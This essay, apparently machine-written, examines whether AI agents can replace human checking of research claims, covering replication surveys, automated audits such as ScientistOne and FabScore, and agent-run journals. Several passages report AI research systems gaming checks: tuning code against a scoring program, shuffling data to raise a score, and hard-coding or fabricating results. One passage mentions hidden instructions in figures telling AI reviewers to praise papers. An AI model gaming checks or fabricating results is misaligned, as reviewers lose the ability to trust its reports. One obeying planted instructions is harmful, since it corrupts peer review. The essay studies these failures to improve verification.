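# Automated replication as a substitute for human checking of research claims

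## What replication is, and the argument for leaving it to machines

Replication means repeating a piece of research to find out whether its result holds. It ranges from rerunning the author's code to collecting new data and testing the claim again. Until recently only people did this work, and they did little of it because it is slow and brings few rewards. AI agents can now do parts of it. These agents are programs built on large language models that write and run code over many steps without a person directing each one. Automated replication is any repetition or re-test that such an agent carries out.

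Interest in automating replication has grown because AI helps to produce results faster than people can check them. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, combined usage records from Google's Gemini models with a survey of more than 600 scientists, and concluded that as some stages of research get easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that about 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage in the past two years, and 41% had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses. Among those who save time with AI, 46% use more than a quarter of that time to check its output. The scientists came from online panels, which may over-represent keen users, and some of the delay is in physical experiments, which re-running code cannot speed up.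 Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) also describes a gap between proposing and validating that is widening in most disciplines.

Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, argues that the effort needed to verify one paper, multiplied by the number of papers, has to stay within the total effort the research community can give to checking. For a long time, the work of writing a plausible paper kept the number down. AI has removed much of that work without making verification correspondingly easier. Research by AI systems also does not reliably include what a checker needs. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 working systems and found that 83% release their code, but only 38% release the random seeds or execution logs needed to reproduce a particular run.

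### Four kinds of check

"Replication" covers several activities, and fields disagree about what to call them. *A framework for evaluating reproducibility and replicability in economics* (Dreber and Johannesson, 2025) reserves "reproducibility" for three types of test on the original data and "replicability" for two types of test on new data. Combining the two types that use new data leaves four kinds of test: re-running, re-implementation, reanalysis and replication on new data.

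An invented study shows how they differ. A researcher surveys 1,200 employees, 600 who work from home at least two days a week and 600 who do not, and asks them to rate their job satisfaction from 0 to 10. The researcher fits the regression

satisfaction = α + β × home + error

where *home* is 1 for the home workers and 0 for the others, so that β is simply the difference between the two groups' average ratings. The paper gives β as 0.40, with a standard error (the typical size of the error that chance puts into such an estimate) of 0.12. It concludes that working from home makes people more satisfied with their jobs.

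Re-running means executing the original code on the original data to check whether it produces the reported numbers. It requires a replication package, which contains the data, code and instructions that authors deposit. In the invented study, re-running would expose a typing error, such as a table that has 0.40 where the script prints 0.04, or a table left over from an older version of the data. It would not expose a mistake inside the script. Suppose the home workers answered on an online form with a "don't know" button, while the office workers answered on paper without that option. Sixty of the 600 home workers press the button, the data file stores each "don't know" as 11, and the script averages those 11s in with the real ratings. If the true average is 7 in both groups, the sixty false ratings raise the home workers' mean by 60 × (11 − 7) / 600 = 0.40, which is the entire published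 effect, and every re-run will reproduce it.

Re-implementation means writing new code from the paper's description alone and comparing the results. Someone who starts from the codebook, which explains what each value in the file means, would probably drop the 11s and find no difference between the groups. A mismatch does not always mean there is an error, because the paper may not have explained how it treated "don't know", and a second programmer may reasonably have treated it differently. This is called underspecification, which means the description leaves open choices that affect the result. Both programmers could also overlook the same line of the codebook and get the same wrong number.

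Suppose instead that there was no coding mistake and the gap of 0.40 is really in the data. In a reanalysis, the checker tests the same claim on the same data but makes their own analytical choices. Managers earn more and also work from home more, so a checker might add salary and occupation to the regression. If β then drops to 0.05, the published conclusion depended on leaving those variables out.

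None of this helps if the 1,200 people were unrepresentative by chance, if the researcher tried twenty comparisons and wrote up the best one, or if someone made the data up. The remedy for those faults is replication on new data, here a survey of another 1,200 employees. But if bosses let their most contented staff work from home, every new survey will show the same gap, and the claim that home working *causes* satisfaction will still be wrong.

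### What people do when they check

Human verification covers more than any of the four. Ma lists its parts: picking out the central claims, finding the evidence for each, recovering unstated assumptions, checking that the evidence supports the claims, judging whether the methods suit the question, and keeping track of the limitations. Each new reader has to repeat all this work. *A Protocol for Structured Robustness Reproductions and Replicability Assessments* (Ankel-Peters, Brodeur and colleagues, 2025) sets out a structured version for economics. The checker reproduces the numbers, commits in advance to a set of alternative analyses and then runs them. The checker also asks whether the authors kept to the analysis plan they had filed, whether the result should carry over to other settings, and whether the measures capture what they are supposed to measure.

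Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff's 2010 paper on public debt became central to arguments for austerity because it linked debt above 90% of national income with sharply lower growth. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (Kubota, Yakura and colleagues, 2026) recounts how a graduate student's replication traced the headline finding to a spreadsheet error, the selective exclusion of some observations and an unusual way of weighting countries. Recalculating the spreadsheet would have exposed only faults that changed the output, but to object to the weighting, someone had to judge how countries should be weighted.

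Most papers are never checked this way. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences*, looked at the policies of 62 journals and found that two (3.2%) checked reproducibility before publication in 2018, and twelve (19.4%) did by mid-2025. At other journals, even sceptical readers usually trust that the tables match the data. So a fair comparison measures automated replication against the checking people actually do, which for a typical paper means that referees read it and perhaps nobody reruns the analysis.

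The best evidence on how much work serious human checking takes, and what it yields, comes from SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme with funding from DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. SCORE produced three papers in *Nature* in April 2026. It involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026).

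Miske and colleagues set out to repeat the original analyses in 600 papers from 2009 to 2018. This took 128 researchers at more than 100 institutions, according to WesternU's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?*, and for most of the papers they got no further than asking for the data. The published version of *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* reports that authors made data available for 144 of the 600. Of the 143 papers that the team assessed, some using data from other sources, 53.6% reproduced precisely and 73.5% at least approximately, which meant effects within 15% of the original and p-values within 0.05. The accepted manuscript, whose totals differ slightly, breaks the results down by what the analysts had. With the original data and code, 88% of papers reproduced at least approximately. When the analysts had the data but had to write the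 code themselves, 73% did, though on only about 22 papers. When they also had to rebuild the dataset from its sources, 38% did. Miske and colleagues acknowledge that some of those failures will be the checkers' own mistakes. They also say that a success shows only that the result was reported accurately, and that the analysis could still be invalid or the design confounded.

In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026) and a large team gave one claim from each of 100 studies to at least five analysts for reanalysis. The 457 analysts, who completed 504 reanalyses, had the original data and article and were asked to test the claim in whatever way they thought best. About 74% of the reanalyses reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. Effect sizes agreed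 much less often than conclusions, with only 34% falling within 0.05 of the original on the scale of Cohen's d, which expresses a difference between groups in standard deviations. Only 34 of the 100 claims were upheld by every analyst who tested them.

These disagreements arose even though the project had already dropped any paper whose numbers failed to reproduce. They do not seem to come from a lack of skill, since self-rated statistical expertise made no visible difference and peer evaluators did not attribute the spread to poor practice. The expertise comparison is a weak test, however, because most analysts rated themselves highly. Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues, in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, found that 72% of significant estimates stayed significant under human reanalysis, and that more experienced teams found less robustness. The disagreement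 is concentrated in particular studies. If every analyst had the same independent 74% chance of agreeing with the original, all five would agree with it on about 22% of claims. The actual figure was 34%, which suggests that some claims survive almost any sensible analysis while others depend heavily on who does the analysis.

The reanalyses took considerable effort to arrange. Of 1,141 volunteers, 459 submitted work by the deadline. Each reanalysis earned a flat fee of $100, so fees came to at most about $50,000. That total excludes the organisers' time and the value of the authorship on a *Nature* paper that analysts were also promised. Aczel and colleagues chose five analysts per study because they judged that they could recruit at most 500 people.

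The scale was similar for replication on new data. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues re-tested 274 positive claims from 164 papers and found a statistically significant result in the original pattern for 55.1% of them. They also tried thirteen criteria for a successful replication, and the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% depending on the criterion. Anyone who wants a machine to pass or fail results must first choose among such criteria.

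Even these projects cover a negligible fraction of the published literature, according to *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues). Automated replication could cover more of it.

### The argument for substitution

The case for letting automated replication take the place of human scrutiny rests on five premises.

1. Agents replicate competently.
2. They do so without using the published answer.
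3. Their errors are largely independent of the original's.
4. A result that replicates is one that a careful human would accept.
5. Re-running enough results costs a bearable amount.

The conclusion is that people can stop scrutinising results that pass.

Each premise rules out a different way that a successful replication could be uninformative, as the home-working study illustrates. An incompetent agent might report a match that it never properly computed. An agent that has seen the figure of 0.40 might adjust its code until it gets 0.40, in effect copying the answer. An agent that honestly writes its own code might still average in the 11s, as the researcher did, and the shared error would then look like confirmation. In the case of the contented staff, every result replicates, but a careful reader would still reject the causal claim. If only a few results are ever checked, the argument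 may be sound for those few and change nothing for the rest.

How much the argument relies on each premise depends on the kind of check. Re-running a study's code requires only modest competence from an agent, but it repeats every mistake in that code, so the check is barely independent. Reanalysis is more independent, but its result is harder to interpret. When one in four human reanalyses fails to reach the original conclusion, a single disagreement from a machine is weak evidence against a paper, and a single agreement is only modest evidence for it.

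The human figures also affect the fourth premise, because careful people who looked at the same data split on two-thirds of the claims. An agent can't reasonably be required to match a consensus that doesn't exist, so a defender of substitution can fairly argue that results which pass an agent's check need only be as trustworthy as results that have been through human checking as it is now done. But the limits of current checking also weaken the case for substitution. At most journals nobody re-runs the code, so an agent that does so replaces no one. Substitution would instead remove the work that referees do perform, reading the argument and judging the design, which is the furthest from what a re-run tests.

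### Substitute or screen

The weaker claim that automated replication is a useful screen before human review is much easier to defend. Kubota and colleagues hold this view. Their prototype writes code from a paper's text, runs it, compares the output with the published tables and reports the discrepancies. They offer it for checks before submission, support for peer reviewers and audits of past literature, with people still making the judgement. Proposals to re-run every result routinely, such as the Replication Engine, could serve as a screen or as a substitute for human checking, depending on whether people still review the results that pass.

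A hypothetical set of 1,000 results, 200 of them wrong, shows how much the replicator's catch rate matters. Say the replicator passes 90% of the sound results, or 720. If it catches 90% of the wrong ones, the other 20 also pass and make up under 3% of everything that passes. If it catches only half, 100 wrong results pass and make up about 12%. Nobody checks those 100 again under substitution, whereas a reviewer still reads them under screening, after the replicator has sent back 100 other wrong results that the reviewer might have missed.

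The 80 sound results that fail are a screen's false alarms, discrepancies where the original has no error that matters. Someone has to take the time to clear each one, and too many will make a screen worthless even if it misses very little. For a substitute, the danger lies in the share of wrong results that pass. That share is also harder to measure, because finding those errors takes the human scrutiny that substitution would end.

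## Proposals to re-run every result automatically

### The Replication Engine

The most ambitious plan for routine checking is Brodeur and Barbarioli's *The Replication Engine*, an essay that the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, published in August 2025. Abel Brodeur and Bruno Barbarioli want AI agents to reproduce the findings of every computational field at the moment of publication. All publishers would share one cloud system, and each manuscript would pass through four agents when its author uploaded it:

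1. A parser lists the results in the paper.
2. A second agent runs the author's code and checks that it produces those results.
3. A third looks for coding errors and irregularities in the data.
4. A fourth tests whether the main results survive reasonable changes to the analysis.

The agents then give each component of the analysis a coloured badge. Green means the regenerated output fully agrees with the paper. Amber means there is a minor divergence that the author should look at before publication, and red means there is a blocking error or an irreparable gap in the evidence.

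These definitions suit re-running better than reanalysis. In the home-working study, the regenerated output would agree with the paper even if controlling for salary and occupation removed most of the effect. The essay has no rule for how much a result may change in reanalysis before it loses its green badge. A strict rule would leave few green badges, given how often human analysts disagreed in the SCORE reanalyses. Brodeur and Barbarioli leave the criteria to specialists in each field.

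They ask the US National Science Foundation (NSF) for $3 million a year for three years, and the government's chief technology officer for $1 million in cloud computing credits. The $10 million pilot would start with 50 journals and 2,500 papers and reach 15,000 papers by the third year. That is about 0.5% of the roughly three million papers that, by their count, appear each year. They expect publishers and universities to pay the costs after the pilot.

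Editors and authors would receive the badges and act on them as they saw fit, and readers would see the results if the paper was published. Two public maps, one of unverified claims spreading through citations and one of groups of collaborators whose work looks fragile, would help people decide where deeper human replication is worthwhile. Used this way, the Replication Engine is a screening tool. But Brodeur and Barbarioli also want federal science agencies to accept the badges in grant reports from the second year, and to require them from the third before extending a grant or awarding a new one. They don't say whether a badge of any color would be enough. If agencies required a green one, a researcher could lose funding over a discrepancy that no person had judged.

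The pilot does not seem to have started. In March 2026 IFP's web page for the proposal still mentioned no funding. But parts of the system exist. In *Scaling Reproducibility*, Xu and Yang (2026) built an AI-assisted workflow that fetches a paper's materials, rebuilds the software environment, runs the code and matches the output to the published regression tables. This covers the work of the first two agents. They applied it to 384 studies from three leading political science journals. Brodeur and Barbarioli also took part in a trial of human and AI-led teams, which Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*. The trial led Brodeur and colleagues to conclude that expert human judgement remains indispensable for now.

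Other organisations are working on related problems. The US health research agency ARPA-H has launched IGoR, a programme that aims to standardise experimental protocols in biomedicine, according to Lab Manager's *ARPA-H Launches AI-Enabled Ecosystem to Address the Replication Crisis*. In the first round of COS's *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, ten teams built automated systems to predict which of 132 social and behavioural science claims would replicate. Such predictions could help to choose which papers to check, but making them does not involve repeating any of the work.

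### Google's audit of AI-written papers

Checks designed for research by AI systems have got further, because their developers could test them on papers they had generated. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google, starts from a standard called Chain-of-Evidence, which requires that a reader can trace every claim through recorded steps to a source, such as a line in an experiment's log or a published article. The paper's audit applies four tests.

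Score verification is the one closest to replication. A language model extracts the main score that the paper reports, and the audit runs the submitted code five times on the benchmark's official scoring program. The reported score passes if it is within a tolerance of

max(1%, 3σ / |s̄|)

where s̄ is the mean of the five scores and σ is their standard deviation. If the runs average 100 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the tolerance is 1.5%, so a paper that reports 101 passes and one that reports 102 fails. Meng and Pfister (2026), in *Science One Framework*, call this a completely independent re-run. It is independent of what the paper reports, but not of the original code.

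The specification test partly makes up for that. Language-model judges read the code and vote on whether it breaks the task's rules, for example by hard-coding answers or exploiting the scoring program. In the reference test, software looks up each bibliography entry in scholarly databases. For method–code alignment, judges vote on whether the code implements the algorithm described in the paper's method section.

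Meng and colleagues ran the audit on four existing research systems and their own, ScientistOne. Each system worked on five problems in computer engineering, such as scheduling database transactions, and wrote three papers on each one. Score verification covers only four of the problems, because the score on the fifth depends on the speed of the hardware. The table lists the failures.

| System | Score did not reproduce | Code broke task rules | References did not exist | Method did not match code |
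|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 7 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 10 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 7 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 12 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 1 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 10 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 3 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 3 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 0 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 1 of 15 |

Systems with the same failure rate can have different faults. In four of AI Scientist-v2's seven failures, the writing stage reported the score from one experiment and submitted the code from another. One such paper reports 25.39, but its submitted code scores 22.79. Some of AutoResearchClaw's failures were only packaging problems, where the program crashed because helper files were missing, and others came from random variation in the scores. DeepScientist's single failure was a paper that treated a cost as something to maximise, which made the worst result look like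 the best.

Human reviewers had to tell these cases apart. They confirmed every flag on scores, rules and references, and a sample of the alignment verdicts. They confirmed only the flags in full, and the judges can miss a violation. One DeepScientist paper used the same forbidden trick as a paper the audit caught, but only two of the five judges objected, so it counts as clean in the table. Meng and colleagues also advise against comparing AI Scientist-v2 with the other systems on task rules and alignment, because its design fitted the benchmark badly.

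ScientistOne's near-perfect record in the audit is less surprising because the same team designed both the system and the audit. Inside ScientistOne, a language model checks each claim in a draft against its evidence and rewrites or removes those that fail, without a person having to approve the final version. The resulting papers have well-supported numbers but may still be weak. An automated reviewer recommended accepting six of ScientistOne's 15 papers, more than for any other system. The problems it reported most often across all five systems were missing comparisons with published methods and tests that never measured a full working system, and the audit covers neither.

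### FabScore

*FABSCORE* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues) checks all the numerical results in a paper, whereas Google's re-run checks one main score. A coding agent lists each result in the tables and text, and each figure label, as a separate claim. It reads the code and stored logs for contradictions, then runs the experiments behind any claim it can't settle by reading. Each claim is classified as verified, as a fabrication of data, experiment or result, or as unverifiable because code or evidence is missing. "Fabrication" here means a mismatch between the paper and its code or output, whether or not anyone meant to deceive.

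Across 144 AI-written papers containing 6,978 claims, FabScore verified 50.0% of the claims, could not verify 28.8% and classed 21.2% as fabricated. The fabrication rate was lowest, at 0.4%, for the 2026 system FARS and highest, at 53.6%, for MLR-Agent, a simpler system from 2025. The older AI Scientist stayed below 14%, perhaps because it worked from fixed datasets and code templates. Chen and colleagues also tested submissions to Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with an AI as the main author, though people could contribute. FabScore found at least one fabricated claim in 16 of the 27 accepted papers and 22 of the 27 rejected ones.

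One of those submissions reported that its method succeeded 85.5% of the time. The paper defined success as reaching the goal within a set number of steps, but the script never measured this and instead added random noise to a fixed success rate of 0.85. A re-run would give roughly the published figure, so the problem can only be found by reading the code. Hard-coded or simulated values like this account for 44.6% of the fabricated experiments, which are the largest category. Even among the 206 claims where the fault lay in the reported number, 86% contradicted the system's own stored records and only 10% contradicted a fresh run. FabScore finds much of this by reading code and stored records, so a green badge that depended on matching output would miss much of what it finds.

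Six human experts reviewed the flags that FabScore raised on 30 of the papers when it used Anthropic's Claude Code as its coding agent. They confirmed 142 of 144, a precision of 98.6%. Chen and colleagues did not measure how many fabrications this version missed, because finding them all by hand would take too much work, but a comparison with OpenAI's Codex suggests that it missed many. With Codex, FabScore raised 337 flags on the same papers, and the experts confirmed 270. If the two agents divided the papers into claims in roughly the same way, the version with Claude Code missed at least 47% of the fabrications. Chen and colleagues chose it anyway because it raises so few false alarms. That is a sensible choice for a screen, but the results it does not flag still need human checking.

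FabScore still found far more than AI reviewers that mostly work from the text. The 38 conference papers with fabrications contained 1,027 of them, and the conference's AI reviewers had raised concerns about 142, or 13.8%. They had raised concerns about 51.9% of the fabricated data but only 10.2% of the fabricated experiments. Most of the reviews that caught something had noticed a contradiction within the paper, and only 4% had noticed a mismatch with the code. But the comparison leaves out any real problems that the reviewers caught and FabScore missed.

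Chen and colleagues offer FabScore as a complement to review but don't specify who should act on a flag. Agents4Science already shows one way to use such a tool. Its *Paper Submissions* page lists an agent's audit of each paper's code next to the review scores. The developers of FARS also audited their system's papers against the underlying code and records, but they recruited human experts as well because, according to *FARS* (2026), automated reviewers rarely supply the judgement needed to assess a hypothesis or the rigour of an experiment.

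### Replicating a chosen few

A different answer to limited checking capacity is to pick the results that matter most. *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications* is a plan for a team of people, on fellowships and later in full-time jobs, who would replicate empirical papers on AI safety. They would rank papers by five criteria:

- how much the paper shapes the way people talk about AI safety, including policy and the practices of leading AI companies
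- how much other important research depends on it
- how unlikely it seems to replicate or generalise
- how much time and money the replication would take
- how recent it is, since a check within weeks of release helps other researchers most

The team would implement each paper from scratch as written, then check what reproducing the reported number can't establish, such as whether the effect appears in only one family of models or whether the authors set up their comparison properly. The team would favour papers that look doubtful, so its failure rate could not be used as an estimate for the whole field.

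People make the decisions at every stage of this plan. If a replication fails, the team asks the original authors for help. If it still can't find the cause, it publishes what it tried without concluding what the failure implies. Authors who disagree can attach a comment to the report. The plan treats a replication as no more trustworthy than the paper it tests, which would be a useful rule for automated systems too.

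Commenters questioned whether the field needs such a team. One asked for an important safety paper that had gone unquestioned for too long. The answer was Redwood Research's "High-stakes alignment via adversarial training", whose authors later acknowledged that parts of their first write-up were misleading. Others suggested that AI companies already replicate the techniques they adopt, to which the reply was that outsiders never see those replications, if they happen. Another objection was that any result that becomes important enough attracts critics anyway. The reply was that a lot of other research may already rest on the result by the time critics arrive. This reply is stronger than the one about companies, and it is also a reason to check results at publication, as the Replication Engine would.

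### Verification-first review

You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, argue that AI in peer review should carry out checks and give reviewers the evidence, instead of imitating their reports or predicting their scores. They support this with a simple model. Verification pressure is

Λ = R × C / B

where R is the number of claims arriving in a given period, C is the cost of getting decisive evidence on one claim, and B is the community's capacity for checking in that period. When Λ is above 1, reviewers can verify only a share q = 1/Λ of the claims. They judge the rest by cheap signals such as small benchmark gains or technical-looking prose. The correlation between a paper's score and its true value is then

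ρ = 1 / √(1 + (1 − q)² r)

where r compares the variance of the errors in those signals with the variance in true value. Take r = 1 and a field that can check half its claims, so that ρ is about 0.89. If submissions grow fivefold and capacity stays the same, q drops to 0.1 and ρ to 0.74. The squared term comes from treating every score as a blend of checked and unchecked judgement. If each paper is instead either checked or not, the square disappears and the two correlations are lower, at about 0.82 and 0.73.

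In the model, an author stops putting any effort into getting things right once (1 − q)γ, the return on polishing signals that take little effort to improve, reaches the return on the first bit of honest work. This can happen even in a field whose scores still track quality well, so a field's good reputation doesn't prevent it.

The model also shows when automated checks would help. You et al. define C as the price of a check divided by its decisiveness, which is rated from 0 to 1. A re-run that costs a tenth as much as a reanalysis but is only a tenth as decisive does not change the pressure. They therefore want AI not only to re-run code but also to repeat experiments with different random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices) and search for conditions under which a result breaks down. Conferences would first check whether a paper's claims correspond to actual code, data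 or proofs, then concentrate deeper checks on the papers that pass. Human reviewers would weigh the evidence.

Ma proposes making papers easier to check by having authors submit a blueprint with each one. The blueprint is a graph that connects each claim to its evidence and assumptions, so a reviewer can examine one connection without reconstructing the whole argument. Software would warn about gaps, such as a claim marked as supported with no evidence attached, but the warnings would not block a paper, and the reviewer "remains the arbiter". Ma acknowledges that nobody has yet fully tested whether blueprints save reviewers time.

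### A journal run by agents

MoltJournal, which Petter Törnberg of the University of Amsterdam launched in November 2026, relies least on people. Torres (2026), in *No. 036* of the newsletter *The Hallway Track*, describes it as a preprint server without an editor-in-chief, where the authors and reviewers are AI agents and software enforces the five rules they work under. To gain the right to publish, an agent has to write reviews that an editor judges adequate. The system draws its review panels from different model families where possible, and anyone can download a log of every submission, review and decision. An agent whose paper gets a bad review revises the paper without needing a person to decide what the review means.

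*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) presents MoltJournal as part of a research programme in which agents do similar scientific work under different rules, so that researchers can compare the results. Nobody has shown that MoltJournal's verdicts are reliable enough for other journals to adopt.

The reason for mixing model families is that models from different developers should be less likely to make the same mistake. Hahnel, in *Preprints.ai*, gives this reason for another review service, which assigns each of its reviewing agents to a different provider. How independent the models' errors are is an empirical question, but a mixed panel can't make up for evidence that none of its models examines. If they all read only the text, they will all miss a hard-coded success rate.

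Most journals are more cautious. According to *This is the Alignment journal development blog series*, a planned journal for AI alignment research would show human reviewers an AI report only after they had filed their own, so that it could not anchor their judgement.

### Learning to pass the check

One objection to all these schemes is that authors, human or AI, will learn to satisfy the check without doing better research. Some already try to. Torres reports that the researcher Nick Brown found hidden instructions in published figures for AI reviewers to give a positive assessment. In an experiment cited by You and colleagues, an AI assistant checked whether papers met the checklist of NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine learning conference. The assistant improved compliance, but authors could satisfy it with made-up justifications.

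AI systems can do the same without intending to cheat. In Google's audit, AI Scientist-v2 could see how the scoring program worked, and in 10 of 15 runs its code imported the program and tuned itself against it. Meng and colleagues attributed most of this to instructions that encouraged the system to try many settings. An AI-Researcher program raised its score on a data-layout task by shuffling values between columns, which destroyed the meaning of the table.

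Training systems to pass a check could make matters worse. Chen and colleagues suggest using FabScore's fabrication rate as a training signal to encourage systems to implement what they describe. But FabScore counts a claim with no code as unverifiable rather than fabricated, so a system could also lower its rate by omitting the code. Rewarding verified claims would remove the benefit of omitting code, but it would also make errors the verifier misses matter more.

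One reply is to keep the checks secret or vary them. An author who knows the ten robustness tests in advance can search for an analysis that passes all ten. If the checker draws ten at random from several hundred, the easiest way to pass is to have a robust result. Picking random seeds after submission works the same way. Withholding these details conflicts somewhat with having open tools, a goal of both the Replication Engine and You and colleagues, but a checker can publish its method and keep only the particular draw secret. Varying the tests does not help with faults that no test in the pool covers.

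You and colleagues also propose thorough audits of a random sample of accepted papers. If 5% of papers are audited and a fragile result always fails an audit, the audits deter an author from publishing one only if the loss from being caught is more than 20 times the gain from publishing. They want the findings to appear as addenda that correct the paper without punishing the author. This is kinder, but it makes a loss that large hard to reach. An AI system has no reputation of its own to lose, so the deterrent would have to fall on whoever runs it.

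Publishing full logs, as MoltJournal does and as You and colleagues recommend, lets readers question a pass as well as a failure. They can see which commands the checker ran and what it skipped, and a better checker can recheck old verdicts later. Ma makes a similarly limited case for blueprints, arguing that a dishonest author can fill one with plausible nonsense, but each false connection is then stated explicitly, so a reviewer can challenge it.

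## Re-running the original code on the original data

Re-running the original code on the original data is easier for an agent than the other kinds of check, and most of the work is getting someone else's files to run.

### From package to verdict

Xu and Yang's workflow for political science looks in a paper's PDF for a link to the replication package and downloads the files. It rewrites file paths that existed only on the author's computer, deals with missing software and converts file formats. It then runs all the code and logs the coefficients, standard errors and sample size of every regression. It also extracts every coefficient from the paper's regression tables, rounds the code's values to the same number of decimal places and looks for exact matches. If too few match, the workflow can try up to three rounds of fixes before it gives a verdict.

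In Xu and Yang's workflow, a language model, Anthropic's Claude, chooses the next step and interprets error messages. Fixed programs do all the arithmetic, so the same version of the workflow always gives the same numbers for the same files. Xu and Yang demonstrate it on a paper about vote buying in Colombia, whose package contains 25 scripts. The workflow reproduced 31 of the paper's 35 coefficients. The other four depended on survey data that the author could not share. The run took under four minutes, including some extra statistical diagnostics.

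*PaperRepro* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes some common obstacles in less tidy replication packages. One script may need a file that another script creates, with no instructions on which to run first. A script may show a figure on the screen without saving it, which leaves nothing to compare with the paper. Long logs can also push important details out of the text that a language model can handle at once. PaperRepro therefore divides the job among four agents. A setup agent works out the order and installs the software, and an execution agent runs the scripts, editing copies of them so that they save the results. A scoring agent compares the results with the paper, and a report agent writes up the findings.

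Zhang and colleagues tested PaperRepro on REPRO-Bench, a benchmark in which systems score the reproducibility of social science papers. PaperRepro matched the benchmark's score 21.9% more often, in relative terms, than the best earlier system. While reviewing its failures, they found and corrected a few mistakes in the benchmark's annotations.

Agents now do this job well when they have complete materials. Of the 384 papers in Xu and Yang's sample, 109 had no replication package and 24 relied on restricted data. The workflow matched every coefficient in the main regression tables for 237 of the remaining 251 papers (94.4%), which counted as full reproduction. SCORE's human analysts reproduced 88% of papers at least approximately when they had the original data and code, though they checked papers from other fields and used a different standard. The main obstacle for older papers is that nobody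 deposited the files. Xu and Yang estimate a full reproduction rate of 29.6% for papers published before the three journals adopted a shared transparency policy in 2015 and 2016, and 79.8% for papers published afterward.

The 237 papers include ten whose code had errors that the workflow had to repair. Correcting a file path cannot affect a result, but other repairs might, in which case the agent is no longer testing the author's analysis. A stricter checker would record each repair and report "reproduces after changes" as a separate verdict. Xu and Yang also do not check figures, descriptive tables or standard errors, so a paper whose coefficients match can pass even if its standard errors are wrong.

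### A perfect match with a wrong result

A match shows only that the published numbers follow from the deposited code and data. The code itself can be wrong, as it was for an article in the *British Journal of Political Science* about misinformation in the 2020 US election. Its authors ran eight experiments on false claims and fact-checks, then surveyed the participants again. One of their conclusions was that fact-checks still had detectable effects more than two weeks later. The *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections* withdraws that conclusion and makes 17 other corrections, many trivial.

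The only statistical support for the two-week claim came from a block of code that someone had copied from another analysis and half edited. The regression for the third wave of the survey used answers from the second wave. With the third-wave answers, an estimated 34% of the original effect remained, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Another line of code should have limited each analysis of people's attitudes to the experiment that tested the relevant claim, but it compared a column of the data with itself. Every row passed, so the analysis included thousands of people who had never seen the claim, which diluted the effect. The corrected effect of fact-checks on attitudes is 0.80 points, compared with a published figure of about 0.2.

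A third fault affected the stars that mark statistically significant results. The script compared p-values as text instead of as numbers. In alphabetical order "1.28e-10" comes after "0.05", so some of the strongest results were printed without stars. The deposited script reproduces the published tables exactly, including the misplaced stars, so an agent that only re-ran it would have passed the tables.

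Re-running the code could have caught one of the article's problems. In the main text, 66% of the effect remained after one week, but the figure in the appendix table was 0.49. The higher figure came from an earlier draft, and nothing in the deposited archive produces it. But a checker would notice this only by comparing the code's output with the sentences of the paper, and Xu and Yang's workflow compares the output only with the regression tables.

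Faults like these are fairly common. *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* (Brodeur, Mikola and Cook, 2024) reports on a project that checked 110 papers from leading economics and political science journals. Over 85% of results reproduced fully, yet about 25% of the studies had coding errors, not counting minor problems such as missing software packages. If both figures are shares of papers, at least one paper in ten reproduced fully despite having a coding error.

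An agent can look for such errors by reading the code, as PaperRepro's execution agent does to a limited extent. Finding errors this way is harder than re-running the code, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the other. Neither reading the code nor re-running it helps if the data are false. Kubota and colleagues mention forensic tests such as GRIM, which checks whether a reported average is arithmetically possible. For example, ten people who each give a whole-number rating cannot average 3.48. But a careful forger can make the arithmetic work, and no such test can establish that anyone collected the data as described.

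### The 2024 trial

The best experiment on both re-running code and detecting errors is the trial by Brodeur and colleagues, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. They randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. The 33 human-only teams could not use AI. The 35 AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT however they liked. Members of the 35 AI-led teams could not read the article or look at the code and data, and had to work entirely through ChatGPT.

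Each team had seven hours to reproduce a few results from a published study, find errors in its code or data, and propose two robustness checks. The organisers had already reproduced the chosen results, so any failure to reproduce them was due to the team, not the paper. At each event, two of the studies contained coding errors that the organisers had found but not made public, so neither the teams nor ChatGPT could look them up.

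| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average time to reproduce them | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

The 37% figure is out of date. The trial's events took place between February and November 2024, and the teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o through a chat window. ChatGPT could run Python itself, but the original analyses were in R and Stata. When it failed to run something, a person had to run its code on their own computer and report the result. Participants described made-up reasoning and long debugging loops. Current agents work directly in the folder with the files and can read an error message, change the script and try again without help.

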